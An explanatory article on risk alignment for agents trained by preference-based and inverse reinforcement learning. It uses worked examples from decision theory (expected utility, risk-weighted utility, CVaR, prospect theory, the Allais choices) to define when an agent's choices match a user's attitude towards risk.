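# Risk alignment in preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning

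## How agents learn from preferences and demonstrations, and where risk enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify the right rewards in advance, so researchers let the agent infer them from a person's judgements or behaviour. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the person compares examples of behaviour and says which is better. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person performs the task, and the agent infers what rewards would explain the person's actions. With either method, the agent acts for a user, often where the outcome depends partly on chance, so it must decide how much risk to take. Risk alignment means that the risks an agent takes for a user match that user's attitude towards risk.

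In *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) introduced the term "risk alignment" for preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning. They consider a user's attitude towards risk a crucial part of what the user wants in fields such as healthcare, autonomous driving and finance. In finance, for example, two investors may agree that more money is better than less but disagree about whether to put their savings into a volatile share. An adviser who knows only that both want more money cannot serve both well.

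### States, actions, policies and returns

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out in its standard form. At each step the agent observes the current state s of the environment and takes an action a. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery level, and its action might be turning left. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

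A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each step, such as 10 for delivering a parcel and −1 for each minute on the road. A reward that depends only on the current state s and action a is called Markovian.

One run through the environment produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

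G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 4 on three successive steps give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.24.

A policy π specifies the agent's action in every state, or a probability for each available action. Because the same policy can produce different trajectories with different returns, the standard approach scores it by its average return, called the expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)]. Training searches for the policy with the highest J.

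### Learning the reward from comparisons

Two groups independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later and is now familiar from the training of language models. Kaufmann and colleagues, who observe that authors often use the two names interchangeably, treat RLHF as the broader category, which includes corrections and natural-language comments as well as comparisons.

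*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which later work often cites as the starting point, describes a method for training agents on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot with an unfamiliar body. The method has three steps.

1. **Compare.** The agent acts, and the system shows a person two short video clips of what it did, each 1 to 2 seconds long. Each clip is a segment, a stretch of a trajectory. The person picks the better one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
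2. **Fit a reward.** A neural network learns a reward function r̂ under which the person's recorded answers are as probable as possible.
3. **Maximise.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can, in expectation.

The three steps run side by side. New behaviour supplies new clips, new answers refine the reward, and the refined reward changes the behaviour.

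The second step needs a link between rewards, which nobody observes, and answers. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write R̂(A) for the sum of predicted rewards over clip A. The model sets the probability that the person prefers A to B at

P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂(B) − R̂(A))).

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If they are equal, it predicts an even split. If clip A scores 1 point higher, its predicted chance of winning is about 73 percent, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. They fit the reward by minimising cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly the predicted probabilities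 match the person's answers. They count an answer of "equally good" as half for each clip and leave out pairs that the person declined to compare.

In their working system, Christiano and colleagues also assume that 10 percent of answers are random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is plainly better. This keeps the predicted probability of choosing any clip below 95 percent, however much higher its estimated reward. Both this assumption and the logistic curve describe noise in a person's answers, not how that person feels about gambles.

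Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games in the study, and about an hour was enough for the backflip. Contractors gave the feedback, working from a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and took 3 to 5 seconds over the average comparison. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

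The user only judges clips of past behavior. The expectation in the third step comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm, and no one asks the user whether an average is the right way to weigh good runs against bad ones.

### Learning the reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour instead of comparisons. An expert drives a car or steers a robot arm, and the learner looks for a reward function that explains what the expert did. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximise the expected return under that reward, as in preference-based learning. Kaufmann and colleagues list several difficulties. Demonstrations do not generally determine the reward, since different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The method needs good demonstrations, and it is hard to produce an agent that outperforms its teacher. People also do not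 always demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Someone may drive in one style and prefer to be driven in another.

### A policy is a lottery over trajectories

In decision theory a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) defines it, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise is a lottery, and so is a medical treatment with known odds of success. For an agent in a Markov decision process, the outcomes are trajectories, and a policy fixes how probable each of them is. If d₀(s₀) is the probability that a run starts in state s₀, then the probability of a whole trajectory under policy π is the product

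d₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The agent controls only the factors marked π. It can remove its own randomness by always taking the same action in the same state, but it cannot influence the starting state or how the environment responds. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when these involve chance, the agent cannot reliably bring about any particular trajectory. It can only choose between distributions, or lotteries, over trajectories, so its choice of policy also determines the risk it takes.

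*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such lotteries, using a simulated robot that has to move among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. The robot has seven types of action, such as going forward, slowing down or turning left, and the pedestrians move partly at random. For each scene and action, the researchers ran the simulation 50 times and recorded how close the robot came to a pedestrian, how far it pushed people off their path, how much progress it made, how smooth its path was, and how many collisions occurred. The 50 results for "forward" together describe the lottery the robot chooses when it takes that action. Most of them may be unremarkable, while one or two include a collision.

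Several theorists treat these lotteries as the basic objects of choice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a 2022 paper on when rewards can express a goal, works with preferences over distributions of histories, where a history is the record of what an agent has experienced. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) write L_π for the trajectory lottery that a policy π induces. They compare 17 ways of stating an objective, one of which scores a policy by any function f(L_π) of its lottery. Expected return is one choice of f among many. It scores a lottery by its average return, so how bad the bad cases are and how often they occur affect the score only through that average.

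### A safe policy and a risky one

Skalse and Abate give a simple example that is useful throughout this subject. One policy reliably achieves a return of 5, while another achieves 11 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. We can model this as a choice between two actions in a starting state, with the run ending after one step. The returns can represent amounts of a good, such as money earned or parcels delivered.

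| Policy | Possible returns | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 for certain | 5 |
| Risky | 11 or 0, with equal chance | 5.5 |

A standard agent always takes the gamble, because a policy that picks the risky action with probability q has an expected return of 5 + 0.5q, which is highest when q = 1. More generally, if the chance of receiving 11 is p, the risky action has an expected return of 11p, so the agent prefers it whenever p exceeds 5/11, or about 45 percent.

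Different gambles can also have the same average return. A policy that returned 550 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise would have an expected return of 5.5, so a standard agent would rank it equal to the even chance of 11. Skalse and Abate note more generally that, by default, an agent may pursue a high reward it will rarely get, provided the expected return stays high.

Many users would decline the gamble and take the 5. Skalse and Abate give an example with money. A certain 900,000 dollars has a lower expected payoff than a 50 percent chance of 2,000,000, yet they think most people would take the certain sum, in part because two million dollars is less than twice as good as 900,000. They base this on common experience, but the argument requires only that some users have such preferences. An agent that maximises the expected amount of money makes the wrong choice for these users,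 even though its assumption that they prefer more money to less is correct.

*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) observes that most methods in both preference-based reinforcement learning and RLHF optimise a mean reward.

### The first tests of risk alignment

Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, set out their proposal in a one-page abstract dated 26 April 2023. ChatGPT had by then made RLHF widely known, and they saw it as a promising approach to AI alignment, the problem of building agents that share and effectively pursue their users' preferences. They justify the new term by arguing that if those preferences include an attitude towards risk, an agent is not genuinely aligned until it also acts in accordance with that attitude.

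They also designed experiments to evaluate how risk-aligned a preference-based agent is. They tested the agent of Christiano and colleagues in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves from square to square. The abstract gives no figures, but it identifies two shortcomings of current agents: the comparisons may contain no information about risk, and the learning algorithm does not represent risk explicitly.

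A year and a half later, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) used the same term for AI systems that act as a user's proxy. It described preference modelling as a promising way to build them, partly because the usual methods for eliciting a person's attitude towards risk resemble the comparisons that preference-based reinforcement learning already uses.

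## How an attitude towards risk is defined

We can find someone's attitude towards a risk by asking whether they prefer a lottery or its expected value for certain. The risky policy in the example above returns 11 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected value is 5.5. A user who prefers a certain 5.5 is risk-averse towards this lottery, one who prefers the lottery is risk-seeking, and one who is indifferent is risk-neutral.

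The certainty equivalent measures how strong the attitude is. It is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the lottery. The History of Economic Thought Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines the risk premium as the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. If a lottery has an expected value of 5.5 and a user finds it as good as a sure 4, the premium is 1.5, the amount she would give up on average to be rid of the risk. The premium is positive for a risk-averse person, zero for a risk-neutral one and negative for a risk-seeking one.

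Whether a risk-averse user takes a gamble depends on how risk-averse she is. If her certainty equivalent for the gamble is 4, she chooses the safe policy, which returns 5. If it is 5.2, she takes the gamble, even though she is still risk-averse.

An attitude towards risk is always an attitude towards risk in some quantity. A person may be averse to risk in money but neutral towards risk in hours of sleep. The quantity can also be a utility, a number that measures how desirable an outcome is to the person. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, points out that a person who maximises expected utility is by definition neutral towards risk in utility, but may still be risk-averse or risk-seeking in wealth. Skalse and Abate describe the same relation between two utility functions. If U₂ is a concave function of U₁ (one that rises less and less steeply as U₁ increases), then an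 agent that maximises the expectation of U₂ is risk-averse with respect to U₁. Calling an agent "risk-neutral" therefore doesn't specify its behaviour unless the quantity is named. A standard reinforcement learning agent is risk-neutral in its return, but its attitude towards risk in money depends on how its rewards vary with money.

### Expected utility: risk aversion as curvature

Under expected utility theory, a person has a utility function u over outcomes and ranks each lottery by the probability-weighted average of its utilities. For a lottery that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ,

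EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms ranks lotteries in this way. In words, the axioms are these:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
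- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance p of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, provided that both come with the same alternative C for the remaining cases.

Stefánsson adds the condition that only the final probabilities matter. For example, a prize for getting three heads in a row from a fair coin must be valued the same as that prize for randomly drawing the one yellow ball among eight, because both have a probability of 1/8.

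The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to trade C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and would end up with the lottery they started with and less money. Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is death, since many people say they would accept no chance of dying for 10 pounds, but Stefánsson notes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a 10-pound note. Completeness is harder to defend for lotteries that nobody will face, and the game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that rationality requires a definite preference between them. Independence has drawn the most criticism.

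The axioms fix u except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. They also provide a way to measure u. If the utility of 0 is set at zero and the utility of 11 at one, the utility of 5 equals the chance of getting 11 instead of 0 that a person considers exactly as good as a sure 5. A person who answers 45 percent is risk-neutral over this range. For a person who answers 67 percent, the first 5 units add more utility than the next 6.

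This second person resembles Alice, a character in Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more, so she would rather have 50 dollars than an even chance of 100 or nothing. For a milder case, suppose her utility for a return x is √x. Her expected utility is then 0.5 × √11, about 1.66, from the risky policy and √5, about 2.24, from the safe one, so she takes the safe one. The certainty equivalent of the risky policy is 2.75, the return whose utility is about 1.66.

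A person who maximises expected utility is risk-averse in a quantity exactly when their utility function u is concave in it, as √x is. They are risk-neutral if u is a straight line and risk-seeking if u is convex, rising more and more steeply. A utility function can also be concave in some ranges and convex in others. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used such a function in 1948 to explain why one person might both insure a house and gamble in a casino.

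How sharply u bends at a point does not by itself measure risk aversion, because multiplying u by ten makes the bend ten times sharper and changes no choice. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related a measure of risk aversion to the premium that a person would pay to avoid a risk. Kenneth Arrow proposed the same measure, now called the Arrow-Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion:

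A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x).

Here u′ is the slope of u and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Multiplying u by ten multiplies both, so the ratio stays the same. HET Website derives the link to the premium from a small risk around a level w, with mean zero and variance σ². The risk changes expected utility by about ½u″(w)σ², and paying a premium π lowers utility by about u′(w)π. Setting the two losses equal gives

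π ≈ ½ σ² A(w).

For Alice, A(x) = 1/(2x). An even chance of 5 or 6 has a variance of 0.25 around 5.5, so the formula gives a premium of about 0.011, which agrees with the exact figure. For the risky policy it gives 1.375, half the true premium of 2.75, because the formula is accurate only for small risks and a gamble between 0 and 11 is not small. Pratt also proved that if one person's A(x) is higher than another's at every x, that person's premium is at least as large for every gamble, large or small.

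Alice's A(x) falls as x rises, so she becomes more willing to gamble as she gets richer. If she already has 20 units and her utility depends on the total, she takes the gamble, because the average of √31 and √20 is slightly above √25. She starts accepting it once she has a little more than 10 units. A user with the utility function −exp(−ax) has a constant A(x) = a, so what she already owns doesn't affect her choice. She declines the gamble whenever a exceeds about 0.033. Even within expected utility theory, then, an agent needs to know whether the user's attitude applies to the return of one run or to everything she will have afterwards.

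### Risk-weighted utility: risk aversion as a weight on probabilities

Buchak contrasts Alice with Bob, who gets as much pleasure from the second 50 dollars as from the first. Bob also prefers a sure 50 dollars to an even chance of 100 or nothing, because he would rather guarantee himself something than risk getting nothing. If we assume that both maximise expected utility, we have to give Bob a concave utility function too, even though he values the second 50 dollars as much as the first.

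Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, represents Bob's caution separately. It starts from another way of writing expected utility. For a gamble that yields a better outcome y with probability p, and otherwise a worse outcome x,

EU = u(x) + p × [u(y) − u(x)].

The person is sure of at least u(x) and has a chance p of the gain on top of it. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is a risk function that sets how much weight the person gives to a gain that comes with probability p. For more than two outcomes, order them from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and write qᵢ for the probability of getting xᵢ or better. Then

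REU = u(x₁) + r(q₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is convex, as p² is, the person gives proportionally less weight to less likely gains, and so avoids risk. If r is concave, the person favours risk.

Let Bob's utility equal the return, and let r(p) = p². The risky policy is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to him, which is also its certainty equivalent for Alice. Their certainty equivalents match for any gamble that yields x with probability p and otherwise 0, because Alice's is (p√x)² and Bob's is p²x. They therefore make the same choices between gambles of this kind, and between one of them and a sure amount. The measuring procedure above uses only such choices, so it would find the same utility function for both.

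Alice and Bob value a gamble differently when its worst outcome is better than nothing. For example, an even chance of 16 or 4 is worth 10 on average. Alice's expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, so her certainty equivalent is 9. For Bob the gamble is worth 4 + 0.25 × 12 = 7. An agent choosing between this gamble and a sure 8 would have to take the gamble for Alice and the sure 8 for Bob. Their choices can also differ when they already have wealth. If each starts with 20 units, Alice takes the 11-or-nothing gamble over a sure 5, while Bob still declines it, because for him the extra 20 adds the same amount to both options.

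Bob's utility is linear only to keep the example simple. A person can have both a concave u and a convex r, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) reports a theorem that a full set of preferences between gambles determines each of them separately. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* gives a practical reason for distinguishing them. Two diners may avoid the same restaurant, one because she dislikes the food and the other because she fears not getting a table. Only the second would change her mind if a table were certain, but a single number for how much each values going there would hide this difference.

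### Conditional value at risk as a special case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.05 and a hundred equally likely outcomes, it is the average of the worst five. With α = 1 it is the expected value, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

In the running example, the worst half of the cases under the risky policy all return 0, so its CVaR is 0 for every α up to 0.5. Beyond that, some of the 11s come in, and

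CVaR = 11 × (α − 0.5) / α.

The risky policy's CVaR is about 3.67 at α = 0.75 and reaches 5 at α = 11/12, or about 0.92. The safe policy's CVaR is 5 at every α, so the safe policy is better under this criterion for every α below 11/12.

Risk-weighted utility yields the same criterion if utility equals the return and the risk function is

r(p) = max(0, (p − 1 + α) / α).

This function stays at zero until p reaches 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. A gain that occurs only in the best 1 − α of cases therefore gets no weight. With α = 0.5, raising the prize in the risky policy from 11 to 11 million would not change how that policy is valued.

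CVaR and Bob's squared weights can agree on some gambles but not on others. With α = 2/3, r(0.5) is 0.25, as it is for Bob, so both assign the same value to every even-chance gamble, including 2.75 to the risky policy. But a 30 percent chance of 100 is worth 9 to Bob and nothing under CVaR with that α. An agent that uses this CVaR for Bob can therefore appear to match his preferences on coin flips but ignore any prize with a probability below one third.

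### Prospect theory: gains and losses from a reference point

Curvature and probability weights both leave out whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, which people commonly attend to. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 why curvature is a poor substitute for this distinction. If a person maximises expected utility and, at any level of wealth, would turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110, she must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any sum, however large.

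Rabin's argument, which Stefánsson retells with a smaller bet, starts with someone who refuses an even chance of losing 10 dollars or winning 11. If diminishing utility explains her refusal, the eleventh dollar above her present wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the tenth-to-last dollar she already has. If she would also refuse the bet when she was 21 dollars richer, the value of a dollar falls by that factor again, and so on. The 880th extra dollar is then worth at most 1/2,000 as much to her as the last one she has. Many people refuse small bets, but few value money like that. Bob's squared weights do not have this consequence. He refuses an even chance of losing 100 or winning 110, but accepts an even chance of losing 1,000 once the possible gain exceeds 3,000.

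Rabin suggested loss aversion as the explanation, meaning that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Loss aversion is central to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose, not how they ought to. In this theory, outcomes are changes from a reference point, usually the status quo. A value function v, which is steeper for losses than for gains, assigns a value to each change, and a function w transforms the probabilities.

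The reference point alone can decide which policy a user prefers in the running example. Suppose that she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, but otherwise values returns linearly and does not distort probabilities. If her reference point is 0, neither policy can produce a loss, and she takes the gamble because it is worth 5.5 and the safe policy is worth 5. If she already regards the safe 5 as hers, the gamble offers a gain of 6 or a loss of 5. Its value is then 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 × 5 = −2, and she declines it because the safe policy is worth 0.

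People also tend to be risk-seeking when they face losses. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* cites a 1966 experiment whose subjects were indifferent between a certain loss of 100 and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of losing 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing nothing, which loses 160 on average. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, subjects chose between two responses to an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option, but when they described the same results as deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble.

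For gambles that may also yield nothing, the 1979 theory transforms the probability of each gain separately, which can give a better gamble a lower value. If w(p) = p² and values are linear, a 90 percent chance of 10 is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If half of the winning cases pay 11 instead, the gamble is better, yet its value drops to 0.2025 × 10 + 0.2025 × 11, or about 4.25. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, avoids this by applying the weights to ranked outcomes, separately for gains and for losses. With the same squared weights, it gives the better gamble a higher value of 0.81 × 10 + 0.2025 × 1, or about 8.3. In a summary of her book on risk, Buchak (2017) counts cumulative prospect theory among the rank-dependent theories, which include her own.

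### The Allais choices

Bob's aversion to risk and Alice's look alike in many gambles, so one might hope that some utility function would always do for Bob. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in 1953 that rules this out for many people. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in dollars:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
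| L1 | 0 | 5 million | 0 |
| L2 | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| L3 | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| L4 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

Asked to choose between L1 and L2, most people take L1, since a 10 percent chance of 5 million seems better than an 11 percent chance of 1 million. Asked to choose between L3 and L4, most take the certain million of L4. Buchak shows that no utilities fit both choices. Preferring L1 to L2 requires

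0.10 u(5 million) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1 million),

and preferring L4 to L3 requires exactly the reverse. This holds whatever the shape of u, and the argument needs no assumption about what the person feels.

The table shows that the Allais choices violate the independence axiom. L1 and L2 give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. On the remaining tickets, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. Under the independence axiom, tickets that give the same prize in both options must not affect the choice, so anyone who chooses L1 over L2 must also choose L3 over L4. Tickets 12 to 100 do affect people who make the Allais choices, because the prize on those tickets determines whether they are giving up a certainty.

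Some risk functions can accommodate the Allais choices, but others cannot. With linear utility and Bob's squared weights, L3 is worth about 1.02 million, slightly more than the sure million of L4, so Bob would not make them both. With cubed weights, L3 falls to about 0.97 million, so L4 is preferred, and L1 (worth 5,000 dollars) is still preferred to L2 (worth 1,331). CVaR of the money cannot produce both choices at any α, because L1 is strictly better than L2 only when α is above 0.9025, and L4 is strictly better than L3 only when α is below 0.9025. An agent that uses a risk function may therefore still be unable to represent what many people choose.

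### The defence of expected utility

A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses to the Allais choices: give up expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the options so that the choices no longer conflict with the theory. According to Stefánsson, most economists accept that people depart from expected utility theory but still regard it as the correct standard for rational choice. Savage, who had developed his own version of the theory, made the Allais choices himself, then concluded that he had made a mistake and changed his preferences.

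The most widely discussed argument that such choices are mistakes concerns plans. Suppose the person first learns whether the ticket is among numbers 1 to 11 and, if it is, chooses between a sure million and a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million. Someone with the Allais preferences plans to gamble if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, and to take the sure million if those tickets pay a million. But once the person knows that the ticket is not among those 89, the decision is the same in both cases. If they care only about the prizes still possible, they will abandon one of the two plans. Expected utility maximisers never face this problem. A defender of the Allais choices can answer that the prizes one might have won still matter, or that a person can stick to a plan. For an agent whose policy runs over many steps, the same problem arises in deciding when to apply a risk measure, which a later section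 discusses.

Redescribing the outcomes makes it possible to keep both the theory and the choices. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million, the argument goes, is a different outcome from just ending up with nothing, because it comes with regret. If L3 contains "nothing, with regret" and L1 only "nothing", the two inequalities no longer contradict each other. But the regret may have to be severe. If nothing has a utility of 0, a million has a utility of 1, and 5 million has a utility of 1.2, the person chooses L4 over L3 only if "nothing, with regret" has a utility below −1. The regret must then lower utility by more than gaining a million dollars raises it.

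Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can if outcomes are redescribed. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry records two worries about redescription. First, if any difference in circumstances may count as a difference in outcome, the axioms no longer exclude anything. Even someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can claim that each option is a different outcome depending on the alternative. Second, the theory requires preferences over every lottery that can be built from the outcomes, including impossible ones such as a guarantee of "nothing, with regret at having taken a risk", since accepting a guarantee involves no risk.

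Redescription raises a further problem for an agent that scores trajectories. The runs that end with nothing under L1 and L3 may match in every state and action after the choice of lottery. A score based only on the prize and the steps that led to it would then be the same for both runs. To give them different utilities, the agent would need a record of the options it had passed over.

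## What it means for an agent to be risk-aligned

The theories above represent attitudes towards risk differently, but under each one a user ranks lotteries from better to worse. A definition of risk alignment needs only this ranking, so it applies equally to Alice, whose utility is the square root of her return, and to Bob, who gives less weight to unlikely gains.

Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz state the requirement in words and do not specify how much of the user's ranking the agent has to share, or in which environments. The formal versions below are a reconstruction. They follow the structure of work that compares reward functions, but replace expected return with the user's ranking of lotteries.

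### From a single choice to a class of environments

Suppose that an agent and its user agree on the return of every trajectory in a given environment, and that both prefer a higher guaranteed return to a lower one. Any remaining disagreement then concerns risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make a similar distinction between task and risk attitude in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*. In their model of a demonstrator, a reward function describes the task, an increasing utility function U describes the attitude towards risk, and the demonstrator maximises the expectation of U(G), where G is the total return.

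Write L_π for the lottery over returns that policy π produces in E, and L_π ≽ L_π′ if the user finds the first lottery at least as good as the second. The agent is *choice-aligned* in E if it follows a policy π* such that

L_π* ≽ L_π for every policy π available in E.

A choice-aligned agent does what the user would rank first, but it may compare the policies it rejects quite differently from her. The agent is *ranking-aligned* in E if, for all policies π and π′,

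the agent ranks π at least as high as π′ exactly when L_π ≽ L_π′.

A ranking-aligned agent that follows its own top-ranked policy is also choice-aligned. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two corresponding relations between reward functions. Two reward functions can order all policies in a given environment the same way (ranking alignment) or have the same optimal policies there (choice alignment).

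Adding a sure return of 2 to the running example shows the difference. Alice ranks the sure 5 first, then the gamble between 11 and 0, which is worth 2.75 to her, then the sure 2. An agent that considers only the worst case also ranks the sure 5 first, so it is choice-aligned. But it ranks the sure 2 above the gamble, so it will choose wrongly for her if the sure 5 becomes unavailable. This kind of mismatch is also common among reward functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some reward functions share their optimal policies but order the other policies differently.

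The available policies should include those that respond to what has happened so far. Suppose Alice's agent reaches the choice between 5 and the gamble after earning either 0 or 20. She would want it to take the 5 if it has earned 0 and the gamble if it has earned 20. A policy that depends only on the current state can't do both, unless the state includes a record of earnings. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some environments the best policy without such a record has an expected utility 0.5 lower than that of the best policy overall.

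The strongest condition is risk alignment *over a class of environments*, which an agent satisfies if it is ranking-aligned in every environment in the class. If, for every pair of lotteries, the class includes an environment where those two are the only options, then an agent that always chooses correctly must also rank all the lotteries correctly, so choosing correctly and ranking correctly across the class are the same condition.

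### Why redeployment matters

People often train an agent in one environment and use it in another. An agent that chose as its user would on every lottery in training may then face lotteries on which their different attitudes to risk lead to different choices. For example, an agent with Bob's attitude that works for Alice chooses as she would in the running example. If only the environment changes, so that the choice is between a sure 8 and an even chance of 16 or 4, the agent takes the 8, but Alice would have taken the gamble.

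Larger stakes can have the same effect. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure amount of money and a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times a stated average. When the average was 10 dollars, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had certainty equivalents about 5 percent below it. When the average was 10 million dollars, they were roughly 15 percent below it. The researchers imagine a risk-neutral hedge fund manager who tests a model with a small sum before giving it the full portfolio. In the test, the model would turn down a sure 9 dollars for a gamble that averages 10, as the manager wants, but it would later take a sure 9 million dollars over a gamble that averages 10 million.

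The choices were hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent. They also note that a risk attitude that varies with the stakes may be desirable. A manager who is more cautious with large sums needs an agent that is too.

Redeployment can also invalidate what an agent has learned about the task itself. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function inferred from behaviour under one set of transition probabilities may have the wrong optimal policies under another, even if the two sets differ in only one state. Suppose the risky action tosses a fair coin. A reward function that gives 11 for heads and one that gives 11 for tails both average 5.5, so a demonstrator who maximises expected return would behave identically under either. If the coin in the new environment lands heads 90 percent of the time, the gamble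 is worth 9.9 under the first reward function and 1.1 under the second, so it is better than a sure 5 only under the first. A later section covers similar results that Lazzati and Metelli prove for utility functions inferred from demonstrations.

How large the class of environments should be depends on where the agent will be used. For a robot that will only ever work in hospitals, a class of hospital environments would do. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses a very demanding standard for rewards, under which equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies for all starting distributions and all transition probabilities. A large class does not always require many tests. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proves that two specially constructed environments are enough to check an agent across every environment with the same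 states and reward. The proof assumes that the tester sees the agent's entire optimal policy in both. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected return, so it does not show that two environments are enough to check attitudes towards risk.

### Measuring misalignment by regret

Choice alignment is a matter of degree. Brown and colleagues call a policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, its expected return under the human's reward is within ε of the best possible. If the reward is the amount earned, this measure ranks the policies in the wrong order for Alice. The risky policy has the highest expected return, so it counts as perfectly aligned, while the safe policy she prefers falls short by 0.5.

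We can correct this by measuring each lottery by the user's certainty equivalent, CE. The regret of policy π in environment E is

Reg_E(π) = max CE(L_π′) − CE(L_π),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ available in E. Regret is zero exactly when the agent is choice-aligned. For Alice, the safe policy has a certainty equivalent of 5 and the risky policy one of 2.75, so an agent that gambles for her has a regret of 2.25. The gamble does raise her average return by 0.5, but it exposes her to a risk that she would pay 2.75 to avoid, and the difference is her loss.

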